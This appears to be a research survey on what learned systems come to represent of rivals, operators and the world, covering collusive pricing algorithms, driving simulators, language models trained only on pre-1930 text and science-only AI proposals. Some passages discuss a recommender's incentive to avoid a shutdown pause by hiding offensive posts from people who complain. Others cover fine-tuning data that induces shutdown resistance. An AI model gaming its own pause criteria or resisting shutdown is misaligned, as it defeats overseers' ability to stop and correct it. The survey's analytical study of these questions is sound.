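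An algorithm that had learned a general way of dealing with rivals should cope with a new one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs and stopped further learning. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the joint-profit price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The algorithms also undercut an opponent programmed to punish any price cut permanently, and then accepted the punishment. Their table was large enough to hold a better strategy, since the researchers could write working punishment rules into one of the same size.

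This failure is partly due to what the algorithm can observe. If the last two prices are the same, it cannot distinguish a rival that always charges 1.50 from one that charges 1.50 as a punishment. With longer records and training against many different rivals, the algorithm would benefit from an internal state that represents the kind of rival it faces.

Prices can also rise when an algorithm leaves out its rivals altogether, a case that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) examines. In the market above, suppose both sellers charge 1.60. If only one raises its price to 1.70, its sales fall by 21%. If both raise their prices together, each loses only 4%. An algorithm that tracks only its own price and sales would estimate from the second case that demand barely responds to price, and would raise its price again. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes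 high prices caused by such statistical mistakes from those caused by learned strategies. Only a learned strategy could depend on modelling a rival.

Two advertising systems described by Rawat handle competition differently. Meta's bidding program receives data only on its own campaign and treats competing bids as part of the environment. Alibaba first trained bidders separately, which raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers with no keywords in common, but by only 6% for 1,000 that competed. Adding the total purchases of all advertisers to each bidder's reward increased the gain for the competing advertisers to 13%. This gave each bidder an incentive to avoid harming other advertisers, but its inputs were still only its remaining budget, the hour and summary statistics, so it did not necessarily represent any competitor individually.

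### Bringing in the economy and the operators

These systems represent users and rivals because the training data is full of their behaviour. The wider economy usually appears only through its effects on sales. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary randomly and hid the changes from the algorithms, the sellers' share of extra profit fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%, depending on the size of the changes. The algorithms could not set different prices for good and bad times. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), similar algorithms get one extra input, the state of demand, which brings a small part of the economy into their data. They learn to price differently in booms.

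An algorithm can have a reason to respond to something in the economy without having a reason to *control* it. Suppose a shop's algorithm sees the wholesale price and its reward subtracts the cost of stock. It then has a reason to respond to wholesale prices, but if the shop is small, its orders don't move them, so it has no reason to try to control them. A large chain's orders might move them, and then an algorithm with a long enough horizon could gain from holding back purchases to push its supplier's prices down.

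The data usually reflect operators less directly. In Facebook's software, engineers choose how much each business measure counts towards the reward. If those weights never change during training, the system gains nothing from representing the people who set them. Operators can still affect what a system learns. The staff behind the sleep campaign wanted people to watch less, but the recommender received only new clicks, which led it to show more of what kept people watching.

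Meta's bidding program comes closer to having an operator. Its training data covered about 200,000 campaigns, some of which advertisers stopped early. If training treats such a stop as the end of all reward, and poor results make advertisers more likely to stop, then training would favor bids that keep advertisers satisfied. That would meet most of the conditions under which MuZero would gain from modelling its operator. During training, a large network estimates the value of each bid, and it could learn to represent that an advertiser is about to quit. Meta then discards that network and deploys only a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. Those numbers could still reflect advertisers' impatience, but the formula has little capacity to represent it.

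The distinction between responding and controlling also applies to an off switch. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, so that it stops when asked. Suppose engineers pause a recommender whenever complaints pass some limit, and its reward is clicks over several months. The posts it shows affect the number of complaints, and a pause stops the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to prevent the pause. It could do this by showing less offensive posts, which the engineers would welcome, or by showing offensive posts only to people who rarely complain. The diagram is the same for both strategies, and which one the recommender learns depends on whether the training data reveal who complains.

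## Driving simulators: from fleet data to general video

Recommender systems learn about people mostly from clicks, whereas the cameras on a self-driving car record people directly, along with vehicles, buildings and weather. Developers use these recordings to train simulators that generate what the car would see next. The simulators predict the result of a given action, so they are world models even in Yu and colleagues' narrow sense. Some developers now start from a model trained on general video instead of using road recordings alone, which lets researchers ask what the broader training adds.

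### Paths in, pictures out

A driving policy and a simulator usually take turns. In *HelloWorld* (2026), the policy receives images from the car's cameras and chooses a path for the next short interval. The simulator then generates what the cameras would show along that path, and the policy chooses again. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Replaying a recording is simpler, but the recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the car does. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless taxi company Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay.

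A company's own recordings leave gaps in a simulator because they can miss rare events. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles has only a 33% chance of having recorded an event that happens once in 500 million miles. The recordings also contain very little bad driving by the car itself, because trained drivers and cautious software seldom leave the road. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) shows how this distorts predictions. Given a path that swerves off the road, earlier models tended to generate a safe drive anyway, so a policy tested in them could look safer than it was.

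### Adding bad driving

To fill this gap, Yang and colleagues collected 88,000 short clips from CARLA, a hand-written driving simulator where crashes cause no real damage. In some clips a competent program drove, and in others the software picked steering and speed at random. They added these to 85,000 labelled clips of real driving and four million clips from web videos, so the CARLA clips made up only about 2% of the collection.

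ReSim starts from CogVideoX, a general text-to-video generator, and learns by repairing spoiled video. Training adds noise to a real clip and penalises

L = E Σₖ ‖xₖ − D(x̃, t; h, c, a)ₖ‖².

Here x is the real clip in compressed form, x̃ is the noisy copy and t is the amount of noise. D is the network's reconstruction, which also uses the earlier frames h, a command c such as "turn left", and the car's path a. The sum runs over the future frames. With little noise, the network could reconstruct the clip by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how things move. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the share of heavily noised examples from half to two thirds, and added a penalty for errors in how the picture changes over time.

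The video-prediction loss used to train a driving simulator penalizes errors in anything the camera can see, roughly in proportion to how much of the picture that thing changes, whereas MuZero's loss lets a model ignore whatever doesn't affect reward.

| | Vista (an earlier model) | ReSim without CARLA | ReSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, path given (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Path error, no path given (lower is better) | 5.68 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
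| Driving score after choosing between two policies (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 |

The path errors were measured on recordings that ReSim had not trained on. Real footage scores 0.58 on the same measure because estimating a path from video is inexact. The last row uses 300 difficult scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each proposed path, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, picked the better one. Each policy scored about 47 by itself, and always choosing the better path would have scored 94.2. The evidence for dangerous paths, which were the reason for using CARLA, is less exact because it comes from people comparing videos. They preferred ReSim's, both for realism and for following the path.

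CARLA could supply clips of crashes, which widened ReSim's ontology within the domain of traffic. But it could not supply anything its programmers hadn't built, such as an elephant, however randomly the car was steered. Bird and Layzell made the same point about simulated circuits.

### From general video to lidar

Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, is not specific to driving. It turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through for a few minutes at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, and its visual memory goes back about a minute. The user can also change the weather or add a character partway through by typing.

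In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3 to driving. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, but it doesn't produce readings for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo therefore trained it further (*post-training*) to output camera images and also lidar readings matched to Waymo's sensors. Most generative driving models still work mainly with images, according to *World Models*, although production cars also use lidar and radar. Waymo's cars have radar too, but the announcement doesn't mention radar output.

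Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's path, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can set the layout of the scene, including the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also describe what they want in words, from a different time of day to an entirely invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, snow on a street of palm trees, an elephant, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

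Waymo credits Genie 3's pretraining for its simulator's ability to generate situations that its fleet never observed. That is plausible, since road recordings rarely include events such as an encounter with a lion, but Waymo published no comparison with a model trained on the same driving data without Genie 3's pretraining. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and Waymo doesn't seem to have published any since.

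Waymo's fleet presumably had no lidar recording of an elephant, so the model had to combine what elephants look like, learned from video, with how appearance relates to distance, learned from ordinary traffic. With no real recording for comparison, it is hard to tell how well the model did. Waymo could run a fairer test with something its cars do meet, such as horses, by leaving every horse out of the post-training and then comparing generated horses with recorded ones.

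*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports measurements for a comparable NVIDIA system, which generates 11 camera views and the matching lidar readings together. The lidar output closely resembles real recordings in road shape and the position of nearby objects. A faster version, which needs only four steps to turn noise into video, scored better on some measures of picture quality, but its developers still list preserving the slower model's lidar accuracy and object detail as future work. Waymo also has a more efficient variant for long simulations, but without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether it loses detail in the same way.

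If the original domain is whatever Waymo's cars record, then starting from Genie 3 widened the simulator. But engineers achieved this by fitting a broad model, which already covered elephants, to a narrow job, not by training a driving model until it outgrew its subject. Lidar added precision about shape and distance. It can help to separate a real lorry from a picture of one on a billboard, but it adds no new animals. A new type of data widens an ontology only if it carries distinctions that the old data lacked. Sound might do this for a model trained on silent video, because a siren reveals an ambulance that is still around the corner.

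### What the simulator includes of the car

The Waymo World Model generates the view from particular sensors, so its output depends closely on Waymo's hardware. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains why a simulator's cameras need to match the production car's. If they differ in number, calibration, resolution or pixel statistics, the policy will make perception errors that it wouldn't make on the road. When all the recordings come from one set of sensors, fixed parameters can hold these details, so the model doesn't need a state for its cameras. Similarly, a robot with only one arm in view doesn't need a mark to show which arm is its own.

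In a simulated drive across a snowy Golden Gate Bridge, the front camera shows the car's shadow. This is expected from training on video, because in many sunny recordings the car's shadow covers part of the road and moves with the car. The model might represent a solid car body that blocks the sun, or it might only have learned that a dark patch belongs at the bottom of the picture. Engineers could test this by requesting low evening sun from one side. If the model represents the car's body, the shadow should become longer and point in a new direction.

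Nothing that Waymo has published shows the model representing the company, the staff who assist its cars remotely or the computers that run its software. The way the simulator works gives it little reason to. It predicts

p(next images | earlier images, path),

and the path is an input. A remote worker who directs a stopped car around an obstacle changes the path, but once the simulator has the path, it gains almost nothing from knowing who chose it. The same is true of the car's computer. Other drivers are different, because unless an engineer scripts their movements, the model has to predict them.

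ReSim shows how this separation can weaken. Yang and colleagues hid the path in half of the real labelled clips during training so that the model could also predict without one. Without a path, the model has to predict how the car will drive, and they note that it implicitly learns how the car should behave. If engineers did the same with recordings of driverless taxis, remote instructions would help determine the next frames. A model could then predict better by representing that a car stuck behind a lorry is about to get help. But it could predict nearly as well by learning that stuck cars tend to move off after a minute, which would only be *exploiting*.

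### Objects without institutions

Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had driven into work zones. By the definition used here, the state's motor vehicle department is one of the system's operators because it can stop the system. The ban changes which roads the fleet records, but no frame of video shows it taking effect, unlike an elephant in the road, which alters thousands of pixels at once.

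Institutions are also hard for Genie 3 to represent because a licence or a ban acts over months, while the model's memory covers about a minute. On a street, institutions often appear as writing on signs, permits and notices, and Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the user has supplied the words. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the same weakness for the successor that the company previewed in October 2026.

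People's behaviour is probably a better source of social facts. Drivers stop at red lights because of the law, but a model can predict this just as well by representing only the colour of the light. Representing something like authority becomes useful when a police officer waves traffic through on red. General video may therefore teach a model some social facts, mainly those that change what people visibly do within a minute or so.

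Captions can describe differences that images don't show. Two white vans may look identical, but the caption for one may say that it is stolen. A video generator trained with those captions can learn this difference to the extent that it affects the video, perhaps through how the van drives off when a police car appears. If the caption instead names the bank that financed the van, nothing in the video depends on that information, so using it doesn't reduce the training loss.

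A language model attached to the simulator can bring in much more. Google's Gemini models help to steer the system in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* that Gemini observes the scene, breaks goals into steps and checks whether each step succeeded. In a robotics example, it writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had written that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal". In the combined system, Gemini handles goals and was trained on text about companies and regulators, though the image generator may represent no more of these than before. For example, if a user asked for a street on the day a taxi firm loses its licence, Gemini could simply request a row of parked taxis.

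### Lost or unused knowledge

Waymo's elephant examples show that post-training did not erase all knowledge unrelated to ordinary traffic. But Waymo chose the examples, so they don't show how much the model lost. General knowledge that stops appearing in a model's output may be gone, or may remain in the parameters without affecting what the model usually generates.

*StressDream* (2026) shows that a few samples can easily miss what a driving video model is able to produce. It adjusts the random noise from which a video generator starts to make a requested event, such as a collision, more likely. On five test cases, 20 rounds of adjustment gave better matches than the best of 40 random samples. An event's absence from ordinary output is therefore weak evidence that the model can't represent it. Because the requested events were rare driving events, the result provides little evidence about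 knowledge left over from general pretraining.

*M4World* (2026) took a simulator trained on regular driving and adapted it to lorries carrying trees, using only a few clips. Its developers then generated 500 clips of such lorries and added them to 50,000 real ones to train an object detector. The detector found more of the lorries and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes. The quick adaptation suggests that the simulator already represented most of what it needed, although it could also have learned something new quickly. The detector's steady performance is less surprising, because 99% of its training clips were real.

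Other results show that driving models can reuse or extend what they have learned. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which a driving policy made by retraining a simulator beat a policy model with five times as many parameters. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve generated vehicles in situations such as spins and rollovers, which are too rare for ordinary recordings to cover. Both results are limited to driving. There is little evidence about what happens to the rest of a model's general knowledge, which may depend on the training method. Yang and colleagues first trained CogVideoX on driving videos. They then froze the main network and trained only small additions, which leaves the existing parameters intact. Finally, they trained the whole network, which can overwrite those parameters. They report no test on scenes unrelated to driving.

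Waymo could test whether general knowledge survives post-training by asking the model to generate a video of a kitchen before and after. If the adapted model failed, engineers could train it on a few kitchen videos and do the same with a model trained only on driving data. If the adapted model learned faster, that would mean some of its earlier knowledge had survived. Compression may remove more of this knowledge than post-training does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that train smaller "student" models for everyday use. A student that copies its teacher only on driving scenes is unlikely to acquire any knowledge of kitchens the teacher has.

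### The policy that trains in the simulator

Waymo separates the software that drives (the Driver) from the Simulator and from a Critic that judges the driving. The Driver learns partly by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, but it doesn't have to learn everything the Simulator represents. For example, the Simulator has to draw an elephant and a lorry differently in every frame, while the Driver might learn only to slow down for anything large.

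The Driver can also represent things that the Simulator does not. One of its components, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes and passes on hints. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, this component can prompt the Driver to turn around. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car in real time, so faster components do that.

Being able to simulate a scene does not ensure that a car will drive well in it. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), Waymo recalled about 3,800 taxis in May 2026 because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road, three months after it had demonstrated a simulated flood. In June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed work zones on fast roads. DoNews cautions against blaming the world model, since a car may fail to recognise a closure, or may recognise it but prioritise avoiding some other danger.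 Waymo has also not said whether it had trained the Driver on the simulated floods. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a way to separate such causes in tests by running the same policy in two simulators with everything else fixed.

A simulator of this kind only predicts, so any reason to avoid being shut down would have to come from the Driver's rewards. Waymo says these rewards concern safety, traffic law, comfort and progress. When a car drives badly on a real road, the Critic flags the event, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. After an incident in a work zone, the Driver would therefore get examples of how to go around the cones, but those examples need not include any sign that a regulator had complained.

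## Language models trained only on old texts

General video gave driving simulators a wider ontology than road recordings could. Some language model developers instead try to keep subjects out of a model's ontology by training only on text from before a chosen year. The model learns about people, money and law, but not about anything that came later. A model trained on no text from after 1930 should have no state for a digital computer, and so no way to represent what it runs on. These *vintage* models can serve as a partial test of plans to withhold knowledge of people and computers for safety.

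### talkie, TypewriterLM and later models

The best known of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

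The team also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, though leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Bad transcription probably explains some of the remaining difference. In a separate experiment, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

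TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, followed in June. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Because old text is scarce, training went through the collection about 2.6 times.

Hobbyists can now build smaller models of this kind. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, October 2026) extended the idea to Classical Chinese with a model of 983 million parameters, trained on books composed before 1840. The talkie team hoped to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September Levine and colleagues still listed it as a plan.

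### Measuring surprise

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. If the model gives a text the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

BPB = −ln P / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

A byte is about one letter of English, so a 50-letter sentence with a probability of one in 2⁵⁰ scores 1. A less probable sentence of the same length scores higher. Dividing by length makes short and long descriptions comparable.

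Levine and colleagues used Talkie to score how surprising nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* were. The scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, which makes a 50-letter description of a later event about ten million times less probable than one of an earlier event. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60. The scores from Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed nearly flat over the same centuries, so the rise doesn't seem to come from the way Wikipedia describes recent events.

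The measure is imprecise about dates. Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided its surprise by that of a modern model. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840. But the rise began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles that dominate the later training material stop in 1820. When Liu added later court records to a smaller model's training data, that model's rise shrank from 33% to 16%. The curve therefore reflects how much of a period's record is in the training data, which can decline well before the official cutoff.

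It can also barely detect small leaks, because an average over hundreds of events hardly changes if the model has read about a few of them. Liu searched the training books and found at least four that appear to date from after 1840, along with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. None of the tests on the model had revealed them.

### Leaks and their routes

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked about events one at a time. They used 1,744 questions that a modern Gemini model could answer, and had Gemini grade the replies. In the table, a reply counts as correct if it added at least one true, specific fact to the description in the question.

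| | Correct, events before cutoff | Correct, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after fine-tuning | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after fine-tuning on a small set | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, after fine-tuning on a large set | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The cutoff mostly kept later information out. For talkie, 0.9% is about nine of 1,025 events. But a model that can't recall most events from before its cutoff would also fail to recall much of what leaked from after it, so these rates are best read as minimums.

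Some leaks were conspicuous. In one of Levine and colleagues' examples, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered its documents with a program that looked for anachronistic words and phrases, and these facts got past it. It doesn't trace them to particular documents, but vintage training data can let in later information by several routes:

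- *Wrong dates.* A catalogue may date every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, which Luo and colleagues traced to a report on American mineral resources whose first volume appeared in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably thanks to a congressional journal that started in 1789.
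- *Later additions to old works.* An editor's introduction or footnote can discuss events that the original author never saw. Libraries add stamps and catalogue entries, and companies that scan books add their own. A model of nineteenth-century London text sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google".
- *Transcription.* Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately than conventional software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

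Dating is harder when books carry no publication year. Liu's first attempt assigned each Chinese book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting collection ended in 1644, yet it contained twentieth-century material, and a model trained on it could continue a list of emperors' reign names past 1840. For the second attempt, a modern language model sorted most of the books by title, category and opening words. This model supplied only labels, so none of its text entered the training data.

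The Google stamp is a small leak, but it concerns the subject that is supposed to be missing from a vintage model's training data. Old books reach a language model through scanners and software, which can both leave traces in the text. Similarly, AlphaZero's cap on game length put an engineering decision into its training data.

On computing, talkie seems to have stayed fairly well within what its old texts cover, although the evidence is anecdotal. When a user in *Talkie*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, asked about the future of computers, talkie described a steady office job with hours from ten to six. It took "digital computers" to be people who calculate on their fingers.

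### Fine-tuning with a modern judge

A newly pretrained language model continues text and often doesn't answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to hold a conversation, but the training examples usually come from modern people or modern AI systems. Modern knowledge can therefore enter the model during fine-tuning, even if the pretraining texts were perfectly filtered.

Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie in three rounds. First, they trained it on pairs of requests and answers taken from old works with a regular layout, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. In the second round, talkie answered newly generated requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Training then raised the probability of the answers Claude preferred relative to those it rejected, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had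 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Modern influence can enter through these rounds in different ways. The judge can only choose among answers that talkie wrote, so it can reward a numbered list or a leaked fact but can't easily add a fact that talkie never produces. The conversations in the last round include sentences that Claude wrote, which could introduce new material directly.

The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five on requests outside the training set. Some of that gain could come from the model learning this judge's preferences. After reinforcement learning, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie wrote *listicles*, the list-form articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues hope that later vintage models can act as judges themselves.

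*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When talkie wrote its own answers, fine-tuning raised its score from 12.6 to 32.9 out of 100 on tasks such as composing a passage for a given magazine. When the test instead compared the probabilities talkie gave to an authentic answer and to several wrong ones, fine-tuning cut its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference from 44% to 25%. Fine-tuning had improved talkie's replies but made the probabilities it assigned to period texts a worse guide to what people of the time would have written.

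In the table above, talkie's recall of events improved much more, from 8.8% to 53.3%. It probably did not learn most of this history from Claude. A model that only continues text may ramble instead of giving an answer it has stored, and fine-tuning teaches it to reply. The same explanation fits the leaks, which rose from about three events to nine. Fine-tuning can expose a leak that was already in the pretrained model, so testing only that model may miss it.

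### Fine-tuning with old words

Luo and colleagues tried to close this route with a rule about vocabulary. Let V(p) be the words in a historical passage p, and A a short list of common grammatical words such as "the" and "this". A fine-tuning answer based on p was acceptable only if all its words came from

V(p) ∪ A,

and any number in it also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

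The team made two sets of examples this way. For the small one, Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 approved answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then added 30 dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates. For the large one, they trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write the questions, and an AI judge helped select 287,860 pairs.

Both versions recalled about three times as many old events as the pretrained model. However, the restriction probably hurt performance on other tests. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of its head-to-head comparisons with GPT-1900 after training on the small set and 42% after training on the large one. GPT-1900 is a vintage model with less than half as many parameters, and it was fine-tuned on answers that modern AI systems had written freely. Differences in the pretraining data could also have contributed to the result. On a test of following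 precise instructions, the large-set version was statistically indistinguishable from talkie on three of four measures, while the small-set version was worse on all four.

The rule also doesn't exclude every modern influence. Claude's questions didn't have to follow it, and the judges that selected the examples were modern. A vocabulary limit also allows new combinations of old words. If a passage contained "electric", "engine", "store" and "reckon", the rule would permit a fair description of a computer. The large-set version correctly gave 1919 as the founding year of the International Labour Organization, six years after its cutoff, and Luo and colleagues have not found where that information came from.

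### Style, persona and knowledge

Talkie's listicles were a modern habit, but a model can learn to number its paragraphs without learning anything about the world after 1930, so this is not widening as defined here. A change of *persona*, the character in which a model writes, is not widening either, because training can change the persona without changing what the model can distinguish.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model on outdated bird names, and the model then responded as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues also found that training a modern model on insecure computer code produced harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

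Ye and colleagues then automated the search for such data. They generated sets of about 150 requests and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each set, and checked whether a chosen behaviour became more common. In one method, similar to AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly revised descriptions of the better sets. AI judges also assessed whether the data looked ordinary and whether a reader would expect the effect. The search found 6,575 sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 sets, machine learning researchers picked the right behaviour 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

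A small, innocent-looking set of examples can change how a model acts towards its operators, even if the examples contain no information about them. A modern model already has the knowledge it needs for this behaviour from pretraining. A vintage model, trained only on old texts, has read about dismissal, imprisonment and death, so it might learn to plead to keep its position. But unless modern text has leaked into its training data, it lacks the knowledge to form a plan about servers.

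Period style is equally poor evidence that a model's knowledge stops at a given date. Underwood and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra, which obviously knows about computers, was told to write as of a given year in the nineteenth or early twentieth century, a trained classifier usually dated its text to within four years of the target. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a modern model on a few hundred examples gave it a fairly good period style, though readers comparing its text with authentic passages could still tell them apart. Fine-tuning can even improve style at the expense of substance. It raised GPT-4.1's score for sounding authentic from 12 to 88 out of 100 but lowered its score for filling gaps in period texts from 66 to 39.

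Researchers could test whether a persona is hiding knowledge by telling the model trained on bird names to speak as a present-day engineer and explain what a web browser does. A good answer would show that the nineteenth-century persona had only hidden the knowledge. Talkie should fail this test in any persona. If it succeeded after fine-tuning, but the pretrained version failed even with worked examples of how to answer, the knowledge probably came from fine-tuning.

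### Learning to program from examples

A model can work out some of a subject that was kept out of its training data. Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language from 1991. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models of various sizes a few example Python functions, then asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and succeeded if at least one was correct.

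The vintage models were far worse at writing programs than the modern ones, whose web data included code, but they improved slowly with size. Each correct program they wrote was either one simple line or a small edit of an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

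Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the scoring is generous. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which is 63% even if p is only 1%. A model that made small random changes to its examples would sometimes hit on the right one. A better test of understanding would count how often the model chose the minus sign over other edits, and whether it still did so when the function's name no longer contained the word "decode".

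Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, observes that an intelligent person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, and that talkie can't really do so. This fairly describes what talkie can do now, but the person would presumably get explanations, practice and error messages, while talkie got only a handful of examples and no chance to learn from its mistakes.

Even a good score would be weak evidence that a model had inferred the existence of computers. Reversing a cipher takes arithmetic and attention to patterns, and the model could treat Python as an odd notation without supposing that any machine runs it. Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions. One of their examples is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which set out the theory of a general-purpose computing machine. A model with a 1930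 training cutoff that reached Turing's idea would have worked out part of the theory behind the computers it runs on. Researchers would first have to check that the paper had not leaked into its training data.

### Asking a vintage model what it is

The nearest thing to a published test of self-description is by the historian Benjamin Breen. Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, put the question "Who are you?" to the fine-tuned talkie while altering one artificial neuron at a time. The intervention was

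h ← h ± α r w/‖w‖,

where h is the network's activity after a given layer, w is the direction in which the neuron normally pushes that activity, r is the activity's typical size and α sets the strength, from 0.5 to 1.25. Breen began with 400 random neurons, ten in each layer, and pushed each one both up and down. A modern AI model rated the replies without knowing which neuron was involved, and each batch included unaltered runs for comparison.

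The replies included an Egyptian cleanser of sins, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen points out that talkie normally answers as a historical person or a member of a profession, so a human identity doesn't show that an intervention worked. The strong interventions can also create activity that never occurs in normal use. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead for further work, not proof of a stable identity.

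The experiment shows which characters talkie can produce, but it wasn't designed to test whether talkie can infer that it is a machine. Informal conversations don't settle this either. In one posted exchange, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, talkie claimed to be an unmarried man born in Virginia in 1856, but the question asked for a human description. Other language models' self-descriptions are also unreliable. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a direct question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines.

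No published study seems to have given a vintage model evidence about its situation and asked it to work out what it is. Researchers could describe a correspondent who answers within seconds at any hour, forgets each conversation when it ends, writes to thousands of people at once and falls silent when the electric current fails. They could ask talkie what this correspondent might be, then tell it that the same facts apply to itself. Fiction from before 1931 already contained talking machines, so talkie could answer "some kind of automaton". If it gave that answer for the correspondent but still claimed to be a gentleman from Virginia, it would be representing such a machine but not representing itself as one.

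## Proposals for an AI that knows only science

Vintage language models are trained on text that contains little about computers but a great deal about people. Some AI safety researchers have considered training a powerful AI only on science, a stricter restriction meant to give it as little information as possible about the people who run it. Such a system might discover drugs or materials without being able to plan around its operators. Whether the restriction would last depends on how much a capable system could infer about the outside world from science alone.

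### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which read a network's internal activity, to check that it was not modelling anything else. The probes that found chess concepts in AlphaZero are simple tools of this kind. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people.

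Hubinger doesn't expect the training data alone to make the system safe. He thinks that the best possible problem solvers would probably have instrumental goals that conflict with human interests, and hopes that a system that considers only science would not reach that point. But such a system could still create another model that thinks about other things. He therefore suggests that developers could also try to prevent the system from containing any process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such process is myopic.

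Inspecting the system would also be difficult. It might represent its operators only as an unexplained source of interruptions, and a probe for "person" could miss that representation.

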